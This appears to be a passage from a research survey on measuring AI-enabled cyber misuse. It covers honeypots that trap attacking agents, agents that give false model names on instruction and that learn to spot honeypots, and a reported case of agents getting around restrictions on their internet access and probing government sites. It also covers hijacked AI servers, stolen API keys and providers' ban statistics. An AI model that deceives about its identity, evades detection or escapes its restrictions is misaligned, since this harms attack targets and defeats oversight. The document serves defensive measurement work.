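If a honeypot becomes less sensitive, its detections can fall even as more agents attack it. Suppose it catches 80% of agents in one year and 20% in the next. If 10 agents visit in the first year and 20 in the second, detections fall from eight to four. Operators could correct for this by attacking their own honeypots every month with the agents then in common use and recording how many the honeypots catch.

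Defenders have also looked for tests that don't depend on the agent obeying planted instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes 15 techniques against attacking agents, most of which do not use prompt injection. Some exploit the limits of a model's memory, and others use fake credentials designed to appeal to a language model. Candela combined planted text, bait whose meaning only a model would pick up, and a list of behaviours that distinguish agents from people and scanners.

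### Shibboleth's traps

Pasquini and colleagues designed a system called Shibboleth to identify an attacking agent's configuration, meaning its combination of model and harness. The honeypot offers something valuable, such as passwords, but first requires the agent to do something that reveals its configuration. The requirement looks like a normal part of the service rather than an instruction the agent might resist.

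The researchers call each action available to the attacker a gate. A gate could be a login, a form or a request for a file. They define its discriminative power as

*δ*(*g*) = E[TV(*g*(*A*), *g*(*B*))]

where *A* and *B* are two different configurations, *g*(*A*) is the distribution of what *A* enters at the gate, and E is the average over all such pairs. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 if both configurations behave identically and 1 if their entries never overlap.

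Suppose one agent tries the username "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another tries them 40% and 60% of the time. Each probability differs by 0.3, so the total variation (TV) distance is half of their sum, or 0.3. The best possible accuracy when guessing between two equally likely agents is (1 + TV)/2, so someone who knew both distributions and saw one login would be right at most 65% of the time. A paragraph of free text can distinguish the agents much better, because two models rarely write the same paragraph.

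The average, *δ*, can be high even when the gate fails to separate one pair of models. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If a gate separated 104 of them perfectly and the last not at all, *δ* would still be 0.99, but nobody could use the gate to tell whether attackers had switched between the two models in that last pair.

The researchers could not calculate *δ* directly, so they used AI agents to design the traps and improve them by trial and error. In each round, test agents attacked the trap, and another model judged how easily it could tell their records apart. The researchers also asked the attacking agents afterwards whether they had suspected a honeypot.

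### Declared names and writing style

Some of Shibboleth's gates require the agent to state its model. One trap uses MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools and data. The server does not open a session until the agent names its model in a particular format. The server gives no example of the format because agents would copy it.

Agents often answer truthfully, but not consistently. An agent running on Grok-4.6 made 123 connection requests under 69 names, and gave its true name only once. Across all the traps, nearly half of the 16,925 declarations named a model other than the one in use. Many agents used the names of retired models, and 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who simply counted declared names would therefore find heavy use of models that no attacker was running.

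The researchers ignored placeholders and a list of commonly borrowed names, then took the first remaining name. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took the first name of any kind.

Other gates provide behavioural evidence. An agent that connects to the MCP trap must write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it receives the passwords. Software breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to sequences that are rarer across texts, and chooses the known model whose average pattern is closest to the result. Adding a new model requires only a few sample attacks.

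Pasquini and colleagues tested the traps with 15 models, three main harnesses and seven attack tasks. A fourth harness, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5. The second trap in the table imitates an office that approves changes to computer systems, and uses A2A, a protocol for messages between agents:

| Trap and test conditions | Declared name only | Writing style only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
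| MCP, familiar harnesses and tasks | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| MCP, unfamiliar harness | 88% | 41% | 90% |
| MCP, unfamiliar task | 88% | 36% | 91% |
| A2A, familiar harnesses and tasks | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| A2A, unfamiliar harness | 90% | 51% | 92% |
| A2A, unfamiliar task | 90% | 54% | 92% |

Most of the combined accuracy of 90% to 92% comes from agents stating their own names. Writing style adds only two or three percentage points, but it still contains information about the model, since random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time.

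In these laboratory experiments, every visitor was an agent running on one of 15 known models. They included no scripts or human attackers, so they don't measure how often Shibboleth would mistake a person for an agent. A simple script probably couldn't write a plausible risk assessment, but a person could write one or have a chatbot do it.

The mix of models attackers use also affects how reliable the system's identifications are. If 1,000 attacks all came from one model and the system wrongly attributed 10% of them, spread evenly across the other 14 models, each of those would appear to be behind about seven attacks. An analyst might conclude that attackers had started using a model that none of them had used. To estimate the real mix, the analyst would have to correct for how often the system confuses each pair of models.

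A small deployment on the internet has recorded some real attacks, including one by an agent that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers' tests had included neither that model nor that harness, so the names agents give can reveal models the researchers have never sampled. Pasquini and colleagues say such findings are sparse and plan a larger network to track how attackers' choices change.

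### Identifying the harness

The harness has little effect on how an agent writes, so Shibboleth uses a separate trap to identify it. The trap observes three technical habits:

- **Hiding passwords.** Some harnesses replace parts of passwords and access tokens before the model reads them. The trap displays three credentials in different formats. If the agent tries to log in with a shortened version, the missing part indicates which harness removed it.
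- **Waiting.** The trap delays one reply for 150 seconds. One harness may cancel the request after a fixed time, while another lets it continue and returns control to the model.
- **Working in parallel.** The trap records whether several checks arrive together or each waits for the previous one to finish.

The researchers wrote the rules before running the attacks, based on the harnesses' source code and default settings. The rules identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. The percentages for the individual harnesses are consistent with six errors in 72 runs, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 96%.

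Fewer than half of the runs produced a strict match. The researchers identified most of the rest from weaker evidence, such as checks run one at a time, which could have come from the model rather than the harness. An operator could also change a harness's time limits or its rules for hiding passwords, so these signs are better at identifying default settings than a determined attacker's software.

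### What happens when agents lie

Attackers can tell their agents to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models on the A2A trap. The agents gave the assigned false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far because it accepted any valid name. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

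The small drop is more informative than the 77%, because the test used six models and one task, and writing style alone had reached only 54% on the same trap in the main experiment. The agents also had instructions to hide their names but none to change how they wrote. An attacker could have a second model rewrite everything the first one sends, which would probably weaken the method more.

The researchers propose accepting an agent's declared model name only if they already have writing samples from that model, and relying on writing style otherwise. This raised the combined accuracy under concealment from 8% to 79%. However, all three false names in the experiment belonged to models outside the set of 15. An agent that falsely claimed to be one of the 15 would pass the new check and still mislead the system. Researchers who track models over time should therefore publish the declared and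 behavioural results separately, because a sudden gap between them would suggest that attackers had begun to lie.

Trace, another 2026 system, identifies an agent's model family from the commands the agent types on a honeypot server. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it named the correct family in 98% of sessions. Shibboleth scored 90% on a harder task. Trace's test had seven models, each from a different family, in a single scenario. Shibboleth also had to distinguish models within a family, such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and its researchers tested it on unfamiliar tasks and harnesses.

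Ordinary SSH honeypots already record commands, so researchers could apply a method like Trace's to existing logs and estimate how many agents an injection test had missed. They would first need to test it on logs that also contain commands from scripts and people, because a classifier that must choose one of seven model families will assign a family to a human attacker too.

### ARTEX and attacks on chosen targets

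Investigators have clear evidence that criminals use agents. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers have used the open-source attack tool ARTEX since at least August 2026. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

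ARTEX works with models from several companies. The FBI reports that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no noticeable resistance when operators presented the work as security testing. This finding comes from attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that analysts could examine. Careful attackers are less likely to leave their copies exposed, so their choice of models may differ. A network of Shibboleth traps could provide a second source of data with different gaps.

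The number of ARTEX control consoles is hard to determine from reports. The FBI's notice of 13 November cites more than 1,600 exposed consoles in early November. The Hacker News later reported a total of 8,427, based on crawl data from 1 June to 24 November, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the article, *FBI* (2026). The fivefold difference is weak evidence of growth, because a total accumulated over months includes consoles that have since disappeared and counts a console twice if its address changed.

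The unit of harm also varies between versions of the same notice. The 13 November notice states that a compromise of a cloud backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduced the notice six days later, instead describes "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. An incident database could record more than 2,250 intrusions or none beyond the original compromise, depending on which version it used.

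A honeypot such as Palisade's could miss nearly all of this activity. ARTEX operators choose their targets, whereas mass-scanning scripts try every address on the internet and so reach every honeypot. The FBI warns especially about neglected web applications, supplier portals and cloud accounts, which an SSH honeypot doesn't imitate. The internet has about 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses. If each of the 8,427 consoles had attacked 200 of them at random, Palisade's 10 addresses would have received an average of 0.005 visits in total. Advertising the honeypots raises the chance of a visit by an unknown amount.

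Attackers who work from a list of chosen targets may never reach a standalone honeypot. One solution is to put the honeypot behind a real target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) added decoy pages and fake credentials to vulnerable web applications. When a visitor touched one, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

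The researchers tested this against ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It broke into the real application in 20 of 40 tasks without the decoys and in none with them, although only 31 of the 40 runs with decoys were valid. On 20 new tasks, its successes fell from 15 to zero. In about half of the runs with decoys, ARTEX broke into the copy instead.

The copy is useful for measurement because it records attackers who deliberately chose a real organisation. TPG gains the same advantage when it diverts suspicious phone calls to bots. If many companies ran such copies, they could report attacks per company, and companies are a more useful denominator than login attempts. The method would still need a test such as Shibboleth's to separate AI agents from people, because it only identifies attackers. It also worked under easier conditions than a company would face, because each test attacker had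 its own connection. A real attacker who changed address would count as a new visitor.

### Agents that avoid honeypots

Attackers can prompt their agents to look for signs of a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues cite one experiment in which an agent correctly recognised 19% of open-source honeypots without such a prompt and 97% with it. Other researchers have built agents that skip servers they suspect are honeypots. If attackers adopt such agents, honeypots will record fewer complete attacks even as agents become more common elsewhere.

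An attacking agent that suspects too many servers will skip real ones. Agents also often miss some decoys even when they recognise others. Roh and colleagues told ARTEX to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but it still reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled something else as a decoy.

Honeypot operators can run several kinds of honeypot on similar addresses to check whether AI agents are avoiding them. If agents leave a well-known kind after a few requests but keep attacking the others, they have probably recognised it. A drop in attacks at every honeypot would be harder to interpret, because agents might have learned to recognise them all or attackers might have lost interest in that type of server.

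### Testers and researchers among the attackers

Even a correctly identified attacking agent may not belong to a criminal. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that ARTEX's developer intended the tool for authorised security testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

Programs that connect to a website usually identify themselves with a short label called a user agent, but this label doesn't reliably distinguish criminals from security testers. Some ARTEX attacks use labels containing "artex", but the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers may also include reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". Excluding every visitor with such a label would remove some criminals along with the testers.

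The honeypot's location helps more in distinguishing malicious attacks from authorized tests. A hired tester has permission to attack only the client's systems, so they have no legitimate reason to break into a stranger's honeypot. Inside a company's network, the company's own testers may cause many of the alerts, but it can compare the alerts with their schedules. For public honeypots, the main source of false alarms is researchers and hobbyists. Palisade published its method and maintained a public dashboard, which may have encouraged people to send agents to the honeypot just to see whether it would catch them.

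Some attacking agents may have no malicious operator. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used a web security service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The agents also tried to hack public data providers three times, and one attempt involved an Australian government website. The paper links at least some of the activity to groups of agents that earlier investigations had attributed to OpenAI.

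If an AI company's agent broke out of its restrictions and entered a honeypot, the honeypot would record it as an attacker, and Shibboleth might correctly identify its model. But this would be a malfunction, not fraud or intrusion by a user. Telling the two apart requires knowing who started the agent and what they asked it to do, which the target's logs rarely show. An operator can get some evidence by planting credentials for a second fake server and recording what the visitor does there. Installing cryptocurrency-mining software suggests a criminal, while leaving immediately is consistent with a researcher, a cautious criminal or an agent that found nothing relevant to its task.

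## Honeypots that pose as AI services

ARTEX operators use AI to attack ordinary computers. Other intruders target AI systems, either to run models at the owner's expense or to steal the passwords stored there. Researchers study these intruders with honeypots that imitate AI services. The honeypots record attempts to use or take over someone else's AI, whether by a person, a script or an agent, but telling these apart would still take tests like Palisade's.

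### Why private AI servers are exposed

Many of these honeypots imitate Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no built-in login, which does little harm at first because a normal installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But as Xu, Li and colleagues explain in *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), the standard setup for Docker, a popular way of installing server software, accepts connections from anywhere. Tutorials also tell users to allow outside connections so that they can reach their model from other devices. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone who finds such a server can run its models, delete them or install new ones.

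Reported counts of exposed Ollama servers differ greatly. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a Shodan search that listed nearly 20,000, while Xu and colleagues found 152,137. The Shodan figure is roughly the number online at one time. Xu and colleagues counted every internet address where they found a server at least once during 362 days of scanning, from February 2025 to February 2026. On an average day, they found 13,254.

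The cumulative count is high because addresses come and go. Of all the addresses, 26.4% appeared on only one day, and the median was five days. On average, 775 addresses joined each day and 761 left. Many of those joining must have appeared before, because 775 a day would add up to about 280,000 over the period, and only about 142,000 addresses appeared for the first time after the first day. As with the ARTEX consoles, a server is counted again when its address changes, so 152,137 is probably well above the number of separate servers.

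Some of the exposed servers will be honeypots. The most common Ollama version in the scans was 0.1.33, from 2024. Xu and colleagues suggest that people set up some servers and then neglect them, which could explain why that version is so common. But it is also the last version before the fix for a serious security flaw, so a honeypot's designer would have good reason to imitate it.

### How Ollure imitates a model server

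Elzer and colleagues built Ollure, a honeypot that imitates Ollama without running a model. It sends prepared replies in Ollama's format. Without a delay, these would arrive suspiciously fast, so the team timed a real Ollama server and added similar delays. Ollure waits almost a minute longer if a visitor asks for a model that is supposedly not in memory, and it simulates a 512-second download for a model with 8 billion parameters.

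The low-interaction version always shows the same list of models and gives the same answer to every prompt. The medium-interaction version keeps track of each visitor until they have been inactive for 30 minutes, so a model they "installed" appears in their list. It can also do simple sums, repeat words on request and answer some common prompts.

The team ran one honeypot of each version at the cloud company DigitalOcean in Frankfurt and one of each on their Danish university's network. In 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four honeypots recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses:

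| Type of request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the software version or available models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sending a prompt or other text to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The first row shows the share that was purely discovery, but most of the prompts were also tests. About 42,000 were greetings or requests to do a sum or to repeat, reverse or remember a word. Counting these as discovery raises its share to about 94%. Visitors also asked general questions, such as the capital of France. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, interprets a similar question as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

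Substantial tasks were rare. Visitors asked for code in only 51 prompts and for harmful material, such as instructions for making drugs, in 19. They had shown more interest in unrestricted models than these counts suggest, making 501 requests to download models with their refusals removed.

Some attackers tried to read files on the server, make it connect to addresses of their choice, install cryptocurrency-mining software or exhaust its computing power. Others tried to replace a model with an altered one, extract earlier users' conversations or make the model use tools. Elzer and colleagues report attempts in nine of the ten categories on a standard list of LLM security risks. This is good evidence that the attacks varied, but it doesn't show how common each kind was, because a single request is enough for a category to be counted.

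### How one address can distort a count

The median address made two requests to a low-interaction honeypot or three to a medium-interaction one, but one address made 63,690. It must have contacted the low-interaction honeypot at DigitalOcean, because the one at the university received only 47,134 requests in total. It therefore made 41% of the requests to that honeypot and 22% of all requests in the study.

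| | Low interaction | Medium interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 203,303 | 87,584 |
| Different addresses | 1,799 | 1,859 |
| Median requests per address | 2 | 3 |
| Most requests from one address | 63,690 | 16,233 |

The simpler version received more than twice as many requests in total. Judging by the number of addresses, about as many visitors found each version, and judging by the median, a typical visitor was slightly more active on the better imitation. Elzer and colleagues associate the simpler version with longer automated probing. But there were only two honeypots of each kind, so the difference in totals could come from which honeypots a few very active programs happened to find.

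Totals are a poor measure of how many people are attempting misuse, though they are useful for estimating server load. If the busiest address had arrived halfway through a longer study, it could have produced an apparent 28% increase in the total while adding only one to the number of addresses. Counting addresses is also flawed, because it gives a harmless scanner the same weight as a determined intruder, and one person can use many addresses. The median describes ordinary visitors well but provides almost no information about the few who are most active.

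Other honeypots have recorded even more lopsided traffic. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. According to *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days. If the total includes those sessions, the two addresses produced 88% of it.

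A few clients that send many requests can also change which attacks look most common. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 honeypots run by Vectoral, which sells fraud detection. Attempts to bypass a model's restrictions or extract its instructions made up 1.8% of requests but came from only 32 addresses. Probes for servers that connect agents to tools made up 1.4% of requests and came from 2,161 addresses. One client sent the same arithmetic test 6,408 times, more than all the probes for tool servers combined.

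### HIVE-AI and other honeypots

HIVE-AI, by Yáñez and Tobón, imitates five AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Elzer and colleagues point out that it ran briefly at a single site, mainly to test a system for analysing attacks. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a similar trial of a honeypot that imitates 14 services on one server.

| Honeypot | Sites or servers | Days | Requests | Addresses | Requests per site or server per day |
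|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-AI | 1 | 20 | 16,682 | 1,229 | 834 |
| InferD | 1 | 56 | 24,192 | 2,342 | 432 |
| Ollure | 4 | 84 | 290,887 | 2,793 | 866 |
| Vectoral | 14 | about 28 | 426,832 | 11,312 | about 1,090 |

The similarity between HIVE-AI's and Ollure's daily rates is probably a coincidence. Without its busiest address, Ollure's rate falls to 676 a day. The address counts are also hard to compare because they grow more slowly as a study goes on, as counts of callback numbers do.

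A single site also misses many visitors. About 65% of the addresses Ollure recorded contacted only one of its four honeypots, and even the honeypot with the most visitors recorded just over half of them. Hammouchi and Lenzini decline to generalize about attackers from their one server, which seems right.

The share of visitors who try to use a model differs between sources. At least 36% of the addresses Ollure recorded sent a prompt, compared with about 6% of those Vectoral recorded. Vectoral's honeypots also imitate other products and attract scanners looking for passwords or unrelated software, which may account for much of the gap.

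Xu and colleagues' scans could provide a denominator that phone honeypots lack. Researchers could set up several hundred short-lived honeypots and measure what share of them someone tries to hijack within five days. If the honeypots were spread across networks and countries like real exposed servers, that share would be a reasonable estimate of the risk to those servers. Ollure's locations are too narrow for this, because all four of its honeypots were in Germany or Denmark, while China accounted for 29% of the exposure in the scans.

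### Measuring the theft of AI keys

Intruders can also steal API keys, the codes that AI providers use to identify and bill customers. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, they target LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to different providers, because one gateway can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and several others. Some intruders first ask what model is behind the gateway, which could help them decide whether to steal the keys or just use the model.

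Theft attempts are common on honeypots. *Proof Over Prediction*, from the AI security company Zenity, reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's honeypots. Almost 3,000 of these aimed to steal a gateway's keys, and they came from just over 20 addresses. InferD recorded 601 requests carrying programs designed to collect passwords and keys, all from three addresses. Vectoral's honeypots received requests from 1,362 addresses for files that might contain secrets, but many of those visitors may have wanted any password they could find.

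These are counts of attempts, and the number of real keys stolen could be much lower or higher. Planted keys can give a better measure of theft, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. InferD recorded no use of its planted keys in eight weeks. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this to the keys not being in circulation among thieves. Another possible reason is that InferD can detect a planted key only if the thief tries it on InferD. Someone who finds what looks like an OpenAI key will probably try it at OpenAI.

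hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes a better arrangement. He and a colleague placed fake credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in files on their honeypots. They get an alert if a thief tries the credentials at AWS, and the honeypots record which address took them. The researchers could therefore calculate what share of the stolen credentials someone later used, and how quickly. An AWS credential can open many services, though, so an alert would not show that the thief wanted AI. Planted keys for AI providers would answer that question, but the providers would have to report attempts to use them.

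### What intruders' prompts reveal

A fake AI service takes the place of an attacking agent's model, so its operator can read the agent's instructions, which a server honeypot normally doesn't capture. According to Zenity Labs, a client typically sends the whole conversation, the agent's instructions and its list of tools with every request, because the server keeps no memory between requests. The operator may therefore learn what someone intended to do before the agent takes its first step.

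Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs recorded three people trying to use its honeypots in this way:

- One sent the instructions for an agent that looks for security weaknesses and directed it at a French auction website.
- Another sent definitions of 150 tools for attacking networks and cloud systems, but named no target.
- The third connected a coding agent with instructions to analyse websites' code and not to refuse.

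This is strong evidence that people try to run offensive agents on other people's AI servers. The intent behind the agents is less certain. The first agent's instructions included a claim of full authorisation, but that wording came with the software, so it is not evidence either way about whether the auction site had given permission. Using a stranger's server was unauthorised in any case.

The security company Sekoia reported a similar case in October 2026. It ran a fake server for Flowise, a platform that connects language models to databases and other tools. In a single intrusion, someone stole the server's credentials and then tried to turn its AI agent into an assistant for attacks, giving it real-world reconnaissance to work on.

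Many hijackers have more ordinary aims. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a small computer posed as a powerful AI server. Visitors asked it to extract information from a microprocessor's documentation, write an erotic novel and organise social media posts about new security flaws. The first two requests are clearly misuse only because the visitors didn't have permission to use the server.

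The person who writes a prompt may not know that the server belongs to someone else. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, which reproduces a report from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a honeypot that received a real coding session, including file contents, after someone included it in an offer of "free" AI models. The developer may have been a victim of the person who made the offer. Techzine reports on another operation that finds exposed AI systems, checks that they work and sells access to them. Ollure may have recorded preparations for something similar, since 172 requests contained instructions for its model to pose as one of two more capable models. A reseller could use such an instruction to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

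### What is lost when no model answers

Most of these honeypots use prepared replies, so a visitor who asks for a sum can get the wrong answer and then has little reason to send a real task. Discovery may therefore make up a larger share of requests to Ollure than to a real Ollama server, where more visitors would go on to send real tasks.

The tests are also getting harder for honeypots to pass with prepared answers. According to Kaspersky, a scanning program added simple abstract questions in the third week of the experiment, apparently to detect such answers. Visitors to Vectoral's honeypots asked a riddle about sheep, changing the numbers each time. Ollure received 1,536 requests to reverse a string, and nearly every string was different, so a stored list of answers could not have covered them.

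Hammouchi and Lenzini accept this limitation and argue that their honeypot gives only a lower bound on sophisticated activity. They chose not to run a model because it would cost more, give less predictable answers and be open to abuse. A model could also help an intruder attack someone else. But without one, researchers can't see the later steps of an agent's work, such as which tool it chooses after its first result, or tell whether the attack would have succeeded.

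As a compromise, a honeypot could use a small model to answer only visitors' tests, and return the error message of an overloaded server when they send a real task. Researchers could then record more visitors' tasks without carrying them out. They could also randomly assign some visitors to receive prepared replies instead and compare how many in each group submit a task, which would show how much misuse existing honeypots miss.

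## Misuse estimates from AI companies' own usage records

A honeypot that poses as an AI service records only the intruders who find it. A real AI provider handles every request to its models, so it can measure misuse as a share of all use, which a honeypot can't. It can also store conversations, so it could read a random sample and publish the share in which someone attempted fraud or intrusion. No major provider appears to have done this. The companies publish totals of banned accounts and descriptions of selected cases, neither of which shows how common misuse is.

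Providers rarely learn the outcome of misuse, although the output of an agent's tools can reveal some of it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes spies who stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. For an intrusion at an energy company, though, the report gives only the attackers' claim that they could control the car chargers in customers' homes.

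### From a flagged conversation to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company handles suspected misuse in stages:

1. Detection tools flag suspicious activity. These include classifiers, which are programs that recognise prohibited requests. Other leads come from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.
2. Investigators review the activity to find out what the user was doing and how.
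3. If there is enough evidence, they work out who is behind it.
4. The company bans the accounts.
5. It uses the findings to strengthen its safeguards, and publishes some of the cases.

Most bans can't involve much investigation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each account would take more than 650 people working eight hours every day, so software presumably makes most of these decisions.

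Anthropic has published ban totals for four half-years. The table draws on its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and on the January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Change from previous half-year |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | – |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | −37% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | +110% |
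| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | +686% |

Misuse probably did not fall by a third and then rise more than sixteenfold within a year. The ban totals include many people who may not have defrauded or hacked anyone, since Anthropic also bans users for breaking its terms of service or opening an account from an unsupported country. In August 2025 the company mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for the bans, but the January 2026 edition added the terms of service and the regional rules. If the count also became broader, that could explain part of the doubling in late 2025, but not the much larger jump in 2026, because Anthropic described the bans the same way in both of those periods.

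Automated sign-ups are a more likely reason for the jump. Anthropic describes a proxy service, a business that resells access to Claude, that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When the company bans an account in such a network, a new one takes its place, so the same operator can add to the total repeatedly. Fewer than 600 networks of that size could account for all 11.4 million bans.

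Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed, compared with 4% in the second half of 2024. If 11% of all bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes, about 1.2 million accounts were wrongly banned. The true number is probably far lower, because wrongly banned people have more reason to appeal than the operators of automated accounts do. But it is probably higher than 42,000, because some wrongly banned people won't have appealed.

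None of these figures is a misuse rate. The ban page doesn't give the total number of accounts or separate fraud and intrusion from other violations. A breakdown of bans by reason would help more than another overall total, and the company must already record the reason for at least some bans to handle appeals.

### What the 2026 threat reports count

Threat reports describe misuse in much more detail but include very few cases. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and fraud. It gives no rate of misuse and warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

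In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security software could detect its malware. The agents modified and rebuilt any detected program until the software no longer caught it. Investigators found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and collecting over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours.

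In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used agents in a similar way to carry out most of an espionage campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic had found this method among every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals. This is good evidence that the method has spread beyond well-funded groups, but it doesn't show how many attackers use it, because the company chose the cases for their novelty.

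In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Someone who read only the September report might assume that most attackers were letting agents run whole intrusions. The two publications cover partly different periods, but the way Anthropic selected the cases probably explains much of the contrast.

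Guru and colleagues also come closest to reporting a trend. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be under seven percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

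But Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, so the sample was not random. An attacker who runs an agent inside a victim's network probably leaves more detail than someone who asks for a single malicious script. The authors acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The scores also draw on the company's safety classifiers, so an updated classifier could give the same behaviour a higher score.

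The authors also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The rising share of risky accounts does not prove this, because the share would also rise if low-risk attackers left and nobody joined. The 832 accounts are also a tiny part of all enforcement, since Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone.

OpenAI's reports are also collections of case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) names two scam operations and four covert influence operations. Later reports include *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October), which describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Counting these cases would suggest that propaganda is a bigger problem on ChatGPT than fraud, but the company's investigators may just publish propaganda cases most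 often.

The cases suggest that AI can be a small part of an operation. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to make its existing work more efficient. A year later, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian campaign relied on a fake research centre, and much of what the centre published was original work by employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Propaganda falls outside misuse as defined here, but the same problem arises with fraud, where a provider that counts a scam as AI misuse may have logged only the translation of a few messages.

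Google has information that most AI providers lack, because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates security breaches for the victims. Google's reports combine Mandiant's findings with activity on its own Gemini models and other research, so they can include attacks that didn't involve Gemini. But no single denominator would fit all of these sources, and Google doesn't appear to offer one.

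Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems of several agents. Its main case is "exploit_agent", which Russian-speaking hackers used against French websites. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compares software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an attack. Google believes this is the first case in which attackers automated everything from finding a flaw to exploiting it. The case shows that such attacks occur, but an earlier one could have gone unnoticed if its operators had left less evidence.

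The November report also includes counts of exploited zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Google recorded 22 in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count covers all exploited zero-days, whether or not anyone used AI to find them. August is also a single month, and AI may be helping defenders notice attacks they would once have missed.

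### How Clio summarises conversations

Bans and threat reports start with accounts that a company already considers suspicious. A broader method is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, developed at Anthropic to find out what people use Claude for without employees having to read their conversations. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software records simpler facts directly, such as the number of turns.
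2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them by k-means. This method divides points among a fixed number of groups by assigning each point to the nearest centre, recalculating the centres and repeating.
3. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
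4. A model writes a title and description for each group, again leaving out private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
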